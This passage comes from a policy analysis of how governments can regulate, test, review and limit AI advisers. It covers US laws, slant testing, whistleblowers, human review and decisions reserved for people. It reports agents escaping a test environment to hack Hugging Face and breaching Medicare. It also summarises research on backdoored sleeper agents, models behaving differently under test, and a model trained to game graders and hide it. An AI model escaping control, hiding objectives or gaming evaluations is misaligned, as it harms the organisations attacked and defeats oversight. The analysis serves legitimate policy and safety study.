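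The American laws would probably not have helped. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that all three define a critical safety incident the same way, and that three of the four types of incident require actual harm. It was discussing a more serious case in July, in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A California official told Mission Local that even this "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The Medicare breach, which injured nobody, would be even less likely to meet it.

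If the laws had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach to California by about 27 August and to New York by about 15 August. Both deadlines would have been counted from when OpenAI noticed the breach, and it took up to 54 days to notice. SB 53 does not include foreign governments among the bodies with which California may share such reports.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would address both breaches, but not slanted advice, which reaches the minister through an authorised channel and in the form the minister asked for. Australia's systems failed to detect even a break-in. Reuters'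 *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that prime minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why.

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said that policymakers should first enforce the laws they already have. California is trying to do this. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under public nuisance law and the state's general ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) adds that no court has yet tested the allegations.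 OpenAI says it has been transparent, has published its own technical report and an independent one, and is being singled out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

General law of this kind may be the best American tool against a developer that sells a government supposedly neutral advice while secretly instructing the model not to be neutral. It requires only a provable deception, even if nobody has died and the damage is less than a billion dollars. But deception can be hard to prove. The state complains that its subpoenas produced just "a smattering of publicly available information", and according to Mission Local, the outside investigators OpenAI let in had agreed not to examine whether the company acted properly given what it knew and when.

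### Testing for slant

Regulators would depend less on a developer's honesty if they could detect slant by testing the model. The simplest test is a political questionnaire, but it is unreliable. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found that models answered differently when they had to pick from a list than when they could reply freely, and that small changes in wording also changed their answers.

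Paired requests work better. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes asking models for the same kind of help on behalf of opposing political sides, such as an argument for each American party's health policy, and comparing the replies for depth and willingness to help. Across 1,350 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the two sides evenly 94 per cent of the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97 per cent and Meta's Llama 4 66 per cent. These models are now old, but anyone can repeat the method on new ones. An AI marks the replies, so any bias it has can affect the results, and a test based on the two American parties is a poor guide to how models handle disputes elsewhere, such as one over Dutch farm policy.

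Kun describes an older version of the idea from discrimination research, in which two testers who differ only in a trait such as ethnicity apply to the same landlord. The earlier suggestion that a committee rerun a model with only the growth forecast changed works on the same principle. A ministry could do the same with the contractor's name. The ministry would not need access to the model's training, but it would have to guess which name to change.

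Rare slants also take many tests to find. If a model gives slanted advice in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of seeing slanted advice at least once in *n* random tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An auditor needs about 3,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a slant that affects one request in a thousand, and must then recognise it as more than an ordinary mistake.

Crude steering is usually easy to notice. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed quickly, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. A more careful developer could make the slant appear only in response to a trigger, such as a ministry's letterhead. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws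 when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Models can also behave better in tests than in real use without anyone having planned it. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

Auditors' access to a model can make a large difference to whether they find its hidden flaws. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the automated graders that score models during training, and to conceal this. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data all succeeded. The fourth, which could only put questions to the model as a customer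 does, failed. The experiment was small, with four teams and one model, and the teams knew there was something to look for. Even so, almost every ministry that buys AI advice has the same limited access as the fourth team.

Even an auditor with full access may not be able to tell from the training data what a model will learn. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one model a fondness for owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second model on them. The second model came to favour owls too, provided that both had started from the same base model, even though an auditor reading its training data would have seen only numbers.

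### Employees who speak out

If tests fail to detect a secret instruction, the best evidence may come from an employee who saw it. California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. If a dismissed employee shows that reporting contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. California and Illinois both require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

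California's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers an order to favour one party's tax plans probably doesn't have such a job, and the order is certainly not that kind of risk. The state's general labour law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities, but giving a foreign minister one-sided advice may not break any law.

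A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that the researchers had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers reject this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged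 open disagreement.

The public evidence does not show who is right. Developers do have to protect secrets, including some that would help criminals. But SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and does not protect reports to outside evaluators. Evaluators are often the first people outside the company able to understand a technical warning. Protecting reports to approved evaluators would close this gap and give companies a clear rule about what staff may tell evaluators.

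### Governments as customers

A government can also put pressure on developers by refusing to buy their systems. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) directed federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Suppliers can meet part of the requirement by disclosing the model's instructions, specifications and test results. The order targets political slant more directly than any of the laws above. But it lets the government of the day decide what counts as neutral, and suppliers may shift their models towards the government's opinions to keep their contracts.

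The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic took this power much further. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic sought a rehearing of the appeal on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court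 to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

Both courts could be right, because a supplier's control over a model can be a real danger even if a government cites it to punish the supplier. The majority's premise is hard to dispute, since a company that can retrain a model can change the advice it gives. But this is true of every developer, including whichever one replaces Anthropic, so excluding a single company moves the risk without reducing it. A government worried about influence in general would do better to compare advice from several suppliers and keep a fixed copy of each model on its own computers. A fixed copy prevents later changes, though it doesn't remove a slant that is already there.

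The case also bears on the danger described earlier in the analysis of AI-enabled coups, that a leader could have an AI workforce that refuses nothing. A developer that limits what its models will do for a government is one of the few outside obstacles to that, and a government that can exclude any supplier for setting limits may end up with only suppliers that set none. But nobody elected Anthropic, and a private company that decides which orders an army's AI will carry out has itself gained influence over major decisions. Legislatures could ease the conflict by writing the limits into law, so that neither the supplier nor the ministry sets them alone.

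## Human review of AI recommendations

Human review gives a person the job of examining an AI's recommendation and the power to reject it before it takes effect. It is meant to stop a bad recommendation before it does harm, whereas fines, inquiries and lawsuits mostly come afterward. It appeals to legislators because a government can use AI and still say that a person makes every decision. Review limits the AI's influence only to the extent that reviewers can spot bad recommendations and dare to reject them.

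### What EU law requires

The EU's best-known rule on human review is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly agreed, or if a law allows it and protects the person's interests. In the first two cases, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the result.

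The word "solely" suggests an easy way around the rule. An organisation could have an employee approve every automated result and then claim that a person had decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the decisions, not SCHUFA. The German court that referred the case saw that she would then get no explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not owe her one for a decision it had not made and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

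The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, National Law Review reports. The court based this on how lenders behaved. A low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law. The court left the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

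By the same reasoning, if a ministry almost always adopts an AI adviser's recommendations, the AI is making the ministry's decisions, whoever signs them. But Article 22 covers only decisions about individuals, so it does not apply to a budget or a law. An agency also can't easily tell from the phrase "draws strongly" how often its staff must disagree with a system before the decisions count as their own.

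The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, says that a draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop these changes. The wider GDPR changes were still under negotiation in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

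Article 14 of the AI Act goes further than the GDPR by addressing the quality of the review. It requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign this oversight to competent staff. Under Article 14, suppliers must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output too readily. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, no earlier EU law explicitly mentions a cognitive bias.

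Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that this will work. Automation bias depends partly on the screen and the instructions, which the supplier controls, but also on workload, training and pressure from managers, which the supplier does not control. They fear that suppliers will settle for a notice about the bias, and the experiments on flattery warnings described earlier give little reason to think a notice would help much. A regulator would also struggle to prove a breach, because one mistaken approval does not show that a reviewer was biased, and many decisions have no agreed right answer to compare with.

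The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The European Union blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Even then, the list of high-risk uses will not include drafting budgets or laws, so the finance minister could sign the AI's one-page brief without reading it and not breach Article 14.

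### What a reviewer needs

Human review of an AI recommendation is more than a formality only if the reviewer has enough information, time, competence and authority, and some reason to dissent. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has collected cases in which one or more of these was missing.

A finance minister who has seen only three of forty options mainly lacks information. A lack of time is easier to measure. An official who must clear 120 files in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, enough to notice a missing form but not a flawed forecast.

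Competence means being able to reach a view without the AI's help. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that people who feel unqualified to challenge a specialised system tend to assume that its judgement is better than theirs. This assumption would often be correct if the system were an AGI.

A lack of authority undermined the review of British school grades in 2020. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise results, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

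Reviewers also need a reason to dissent, which is the easiest condition to overlook. An official who follows an AI can cite its good record as a defence, but one who overrules it cannot. Either may still end up in the moral crumple zone, but following the AI usually looks safer. A ministry strengthens this incentive to follow if it treats every override as an inefficiency.

Police in Durham, England, used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the rating. The EDPS recommends that where staff rely this heavily on a system, the organisation should presume that the decision is automated and add safeguards to match. Like the SCHUFA judgment, this recommendation is based on how people actually make the decision rather than on who signs it.

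### What reviewers do

Expertise alone doesn't protect reviewers from being misled by an AI. EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both new and experienced radiologists.

The EU's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either an AI designed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated. They were equally likely to follow either AI, so human oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but not nationality bias.

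Even attentive professionals may have had no way to tell the two systems apart. A reviewer sees one application at a time, and a single rejected woman is not evidence of discrimination. The pattern only appears when somebody compares hundreds of cases. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that participants also often put their company's interests ahead of fairness and needed clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

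Some groups review AI recommendations better than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

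In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the answer against a guide, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, the estimates are 18.2 and 8.3 per cent. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but this made almost no difference to the young members of the public.

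Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap, but they cannot prove it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar, and the cadets were better at the task to begin with. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include people who kept an answer that already agreed with the advice.

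American judges, by contrast, do not seem to rely too much on algorithmic advice. Many courts give them a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and found that judges often overrode the recommendations and showed no sign of over-reliance. In the only randomised trial in real courts, with a sample of 1,891, judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time. Their rate of mistakes did not differ significantly from that of judges who decided without it. The 70 per cent figure does not measure deference, since a judge who never saw the score would often have reached the same result.

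Human overrides can make decisions worse as well as better, because reviewers bring their prejudices along with their knowledge. In one of the studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cover, some of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm, apparently because they gave weight to aggravating details that the algorithm did not have. Others did worse, and they were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted very little. In Virginia, when judges departed from the recommended sentence, they tended to give Black defendants longer ones.

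The scores these judges saw were also crude. Given one defendant who goes on to offend or abscond and one who does not, pretrial tools of this kind rank the first as riskier between 64 and 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Judges have good reason to second-guess such tools, so the finding is weak evidence of how they would treat an AI that was nearly always right and could argue its case.

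### Why people trust both too much and too little

Over-reliance is partly a problem of attention, because checking takes effort and seldom finds an error when the system is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) similarly describes how people who used a tool that simply supplied answers came to rely on it over time and were worse at noticing even obvious errors when it later gave wrong answers.

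Rare errors are hard to spot, even for someone looking for them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for a target among other objects. Participants missed about 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. If a similar effect holds for reading briefs, reviewers will miss a larger share of an AI's errors as the AI improves and makes fewer of them.

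Under-reliance has different causes. A reviewer may have information that the AI lacks, or may have a different aim. For example, a judge who wants a sentence to punish has no reason to follow a forecast of reoffending. People also trust their own reading of a situation, especially under stress. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

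The same reviewer can both accept bad AI advice and reject good advice, and these errors do not cancel out. A reviewer who cannot tell good advice from bad in a given case has to rely on a general level of trust. Someone who follows the AI seven times in ten, whatever it recommends, will over time make both errors. Trusting the AI more would lead them to reject less good advice but accept more bad advice. They can reduce both errors only by getting better at telling good advice from bad.

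Explanations from the AI often fail to help people tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, summarises experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. People did better when they had something to test, such as a source to look up or an inconsistency to notice. Spatola adds that people use explanations well only when checking one takes less effort than doing the task, and when they have a reason to check. A minister should therefore ask the AI for the three figures on which its recommendation depends and where to find them, rather than for a page of reasons.

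### When the reviewer is weaker than the AI

All these problems arise with AIs that are no better than their reviewers. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI faces a further one, which a simple calculation brings out. Suppose an official and an AI answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a tax change will raise at least a certain sum. The official is right 80 per cent of the time and the AI 95 per cent, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. If *h* is the official's accuracy and *a* is the AI's, then:

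share of questions on which they disagree = *a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)

share of those disagreements in which the AI is right = *a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

The table gives the results for 1,000 questions, and repeats the exercise for an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time.

| Out of 1,000 questions | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 760 | 792 |
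| Only the AI right | 190 | 198 |
| Only the official right | 40 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 2 |
| Share of disagreements in which the AI is right | 83% | 96% |

With the 95 per cent AI, the official and the AI disagree on 230 questions, or 23 per cent, and the AI is right on 190 of them. The official would be right 80 per cent of the time by always insisting on their own answer, 95 per cent by always giving way, and 90.5 per cent by giving way in a random 70 per cent of disagreements. In the last case, the official would accept 28 wrong answers from the AI and reject 57 right ones, and so would both over-rely and under-rely on it.

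A veto improves accuracy only if the official can tell when to overrule the AI. If they correctly overrule it in half of the 40 disagreements where it is wrong, they gain 20 right answers. They lose that gain if they also overrule it in 20 of the 190 disagreements where it is right, or about one in ten. With the 99 per cent AI, they would gain only four right answers, and would lose that gain by wrongly overruling it in four of 198 disagreements, or about one in fifty. As the AI improves, the official needs better judgement and has less to gain. Even a reviewer who settled every disagreement correctly would add only 4 percentage points to the accuracy of the first AI and 0.8 to that of the second.

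Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the official and the AI both rely on the same faulty unemployment figures, they will often be wrong together, with no disagreement to reveal the error. If they share 40 mistakes in 1,000 cases instead of 10, with the same overall accuracy as in the first column, the official is right in only 10 of the 170 disagreements and the AI in 94 per cent of them. Private knowledge makes the official more likely to be right in a disagreement, as it did for the judges who noticed aggravating details. But an official who has delegated the reading to the AI will have little private knowledge.

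### What a veto is still worth

There are better reasons than accuracy to keep human review of AI recommendations. If accuracy were the only aim, a government with an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time would do best to abolish the review.

Copies of the same AI make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 local offices face the same kind of question. If their officials are each right 80 per cent of the time, they will make about 20 scattered errors. If all the offices instead use one AI that makes fewer mistakes on average, there will usually be no errors, but occasionally all 100 offices will be wrong together. A government can usually recover from 20 bad decisions more easily than from 100 identical ones.

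Counting the officials' vetoes can expose such a failure. About 20 of the 100 officials should disagree with the AI when it is right, and about 80 when it is wrong. One objection is weak evidence that the AI is wrong, but 80 are very strong evidence if the officials reached their views separately. The same would apply to the twenty finance ministries that buy advice from one developer.

Bad goals are another reason, because the calculation treats the AI's errors as accidents spread evenly over its work. If the AI or its owner has an aim of its own, the errors will cluster where that aim is at stake. An adviser could be right on 99 routine questions and slant the hundredth, which decides who builds the new railway. Its record would be no guide to that case, and might make the reviewer less careful. A sensible reviewer would spend the most time on recommendations that benefit the AI's supplier,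 widen the AI's role or make it harder to replace, however good its record.

Some choices also have no correct answer, so an AI cannot make them more accurately than a person. Economists can forecast what a pension cut would save, but no forecast can settle whether pensioners or taxpayers should bear the cost. Elected ministers have the right to make that choice because voters can remove them, not because they are better at it. Officials can also refuse unlawful orders, which is one of the obstacles to a coup described earlier. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly suggest reading Article 14 as a decision to tolerate some human error so that power does not shift to AI systems.

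An official reviewing an AI's recommendations must be able to reject them and cope with the consequences, but doesn't need to be cleverer than the AI. If a ministry can no longer write a budget without the AI, its minister has the legal power to reject the AI's budget but no practical way to do so. Rejecting a recommendation also doesn't restore a good option that the AI left out.

### Green's objection

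Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks that requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that require it and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, as much of the evidence above suggests. He also argued that the requirement gives agencies and their suppliers a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt systems that the public would otherwise reject. If an algorithm is too unreliable to decide who goes to prison, adding a judge who can't correct it doesn't solve the problem, but makes the algorithm easier to defend and lets the agency blame the judge when something goes wrong.

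Public opinion gives this argument some support. The main objection in the Rutgers survey was to AI deciding without supervision, and even a reviewer with four minutes per file would address that. The argument applies less well to the courts in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, where judges clearly used their discretion, although this made no measurable difference to accuracy.

Green's critics could reply that he has shown only that careless review fails. Several designs try to do better.

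The simplest safeguard is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the AI's answer. This is a cognitive forcing function, a type of technique that Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes as a way to prompt more reflective engagement with an AI's recommendations. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such techniques reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so staff at a ministry that lets them choose their own software probably won't use them. Deciding first also doesn't always prevent over-reliance. Everyone in the West Point study did so, and some still abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. The method suits a benefits officer with a single file better than a minister, who doesn't have time to draft a national budget to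 compare with the AI's.

An agency can also plant errors among the AI's recommendations and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports already do something similar by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Planted errors keep reviewers alert by giving them more to find. If an AI is wrong once in 100 cases, adding four errors per 100 gives reviewers about five to catch. The agency can also use planted errors to estimate a reviewer's detection rate. For a reviewer who catches 30 of 50, the rate is 60 per cent, give or take 14 points. Spatola asks for this kind of test to check whether people can still detect failures after long use of a system.

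Reviewers can be tested by planting errors in the AI's recommendations and counting how many they catch. The errors have to be realistic, and somebody must remove them before they take effect. This works for benefit claims because there are thousands of them. A cabinet makes too few major decisions to measure how often anyone catches errors, although its staff could run the test on the forecasts and summaries used in those decisions. The test also covers only the kinds of error its designers can think of. A reviewer who catches every arithmetic error may still miss a bias that a much more capable AI has deliberately hidden.

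Green proposes replacing reliance on the individual reviewer with institutional review. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for that decision and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. Durham's police, for example, would have had to show beforehand that officers could recognise a bad rating. The public could then examine and reject an agency's plan.

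Institutions can also see patterns that individuals can't. The EU Policy Lab reached a similar conclusion from its own experiment. It calls for continuous monitoring of results, guidance on when to override AI recommendations, and feedback to decision-makers on their own record. Lumbroso points out that the racial pattern in the Virginia case was found only in a later statistical study, partly because judges did not have to record their reasons in a form others could assess.

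Lumbroso proposes that every important choice include a note of what would have changed it. For example, a finance ministry might write that it chose the second option because the AI forecast growth above 1.5 per cent, and that it would otherwise have chosen the first. An auditor could then test that claim with the kind of rerun described earlier. Lumbroso has tried this mainly on software projects, and presents those projects as illustrations rather than proof.

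A panel can be more accurate than its individual members. If nine officials are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right 98 per cent of the time, which beats the AI that is right 95 per cent of the time. Thirteen would narrowly beat the one that is right 99 per cent of the time. Real officials read the same newspapers and trained at the same universities, so they are likely to share some errors and would gain less from voting as a panel. If they all consult the same AI first, they gain almost nothing, because their votes will mostly repeat its opinion. A government that wants independent reviewers has to pay some people to work without its main AI, or with a different one. That would be far too expensive for every benefit claim, but it could be affordable for a national budget, which is set only once a year.

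## Decisions reserved for people

A reserved decision is one that, by law or international agreement, only a person may make. Unlike human review, a reservation settles beforehand who has the authority to decide, however accurate the AI is.

The rule reserves an act, such as passing a sentence, or an office, such as minister, for human beings. It also needs a consequence for breaches, which many existing rules of this kind lack. For example, a court might annul a judgment that a program issued, or a regulator might fine the agency that ran the program.

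An inspector can usually establish whether a person or a program issued a criminal sentence, but it is much harder to find out whether a reviewer thought carefully about it. A rule that reserves a decision for people also needs no adjustment as AI improves, because it doesn't depend on people being more accurate.

### Nuclear weapons

The best-known decision reserved for people is whether to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control it, and a month later the US Congress wrote a related policy into its annual defence act. France and Britain have a broader policy. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) quotes both that policy and the US-Chinese statement.

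| Text | What stays with people | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US-China statement, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement |
| US defence act, December 2024 | Positive human action to carry out the president's decision. AI should also not compromise the checking of orders | Statement of national policy, with no penalty |
| French and British policy | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | National policy |
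| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems | Not legally binding |

The word "informing" in the French and British policy makes a large difference. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged that the alarm was false and told his superiors so. His job was to inform the people who could order a launch. An AI could take over that job without breaching the US-Chinese statement, because a person would still make the decision. The French and British policy would keep a person involved in that job.

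Military planners want AI at this stage. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American command strategy with three parts, called "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is meant mainly for "make sense", where it organises incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. The Pentagon plans to bring nuclear command into the same strategy. The preamble to Resolution 80/23 warns that AI could distort the setting in which leaders decide and shorten the time they have to respond.

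The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Russia, the United States, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea voted against it. No nuclear weapons state supported it, as Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. France and Britain had already promised more than the United States and China, so a vote against the resolution does not mean that a government wants machines to launch missiles. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to a wider hostility to international control of AI.

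Support for the principle has continued to grow among states that cannot enforce it. India, which does have nuclear weapons, said in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use them, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, but all nine of those states boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026).

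Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of a Cold War treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons. Nobody has a comparable instrument to measure how much an AI shaped a warning, and a government could change the software after an inspection.

### Autonomous weapons

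Although the choice of a single target is seldom a major decision, a state's choice to let machines select targets is one. No global treaty specifically reserves that choice for people. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted at the UN for a resolution on autonomous weapons, which Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) describes as a call to negotiate an instrument. Shortly before the vote, a Peruvian ambassador proposed 30 days of negotiations over two years and a draft protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

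The proposal went to a November conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, at about two in the morning on the last night the draft still called for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three the references to negotiating and to prohibitions were gone. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* also reports that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate".

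UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument remained possible. The new mandate supports her view, because it lets experts recommend one. But the governments that opposed binding rules include the United States, Russia and Israel, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). These opponents are among the governments with the most to give up, and each can refuse again in 2028 because decisions require consensus.

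### Courts, legal persons and banned practices

National law goes further, especially on court decisions. Since 1978 French law has forbidden courts to base a decision that assesses someone's behaviour on automated profiling of their personality. China's Supreme People's Court told judges in 2022 that AI may assist them but must never decide a case in their place, however advanced the technology becomes. Italy's AI law of 2025 is unusually broad because it reserves for the judge every decision on interpreting the law and assessing facts and evidence, as well as the ruling itself.

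A Colombian case shows how a court might apply such a rule. A judge had consulted ChatGPT in a case about whether an insurer must pay for an autistic child's treatment. In 2024 the Constitutional Court let the ruling stand because the judge had used the chatbot only after working out the decision. The court gave this timing more weight than whose name was on the ruling. An appeal court can apply that test only if it can find out when the judge used the chatbot, and in most cases it would have little evidence beyond the judge's word.

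Several American states, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, have barred the recognition of AI as a legal person. Legal personhood would let an AI own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. These laws prevent an AI from holding an office that requires a legal person. They do not affect an AI that advises a human office-holder, and they may not stop an AI from running a company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that under some American statutes a founder could put a company under the control of software and then withdraw. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would partly address this by barring AI from serving as a company's director or manager.

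Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain practices outright. Besides the manipulation described earlier, the original list covers:

- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
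- collecting face images indiscriminately to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or political opinions
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions.

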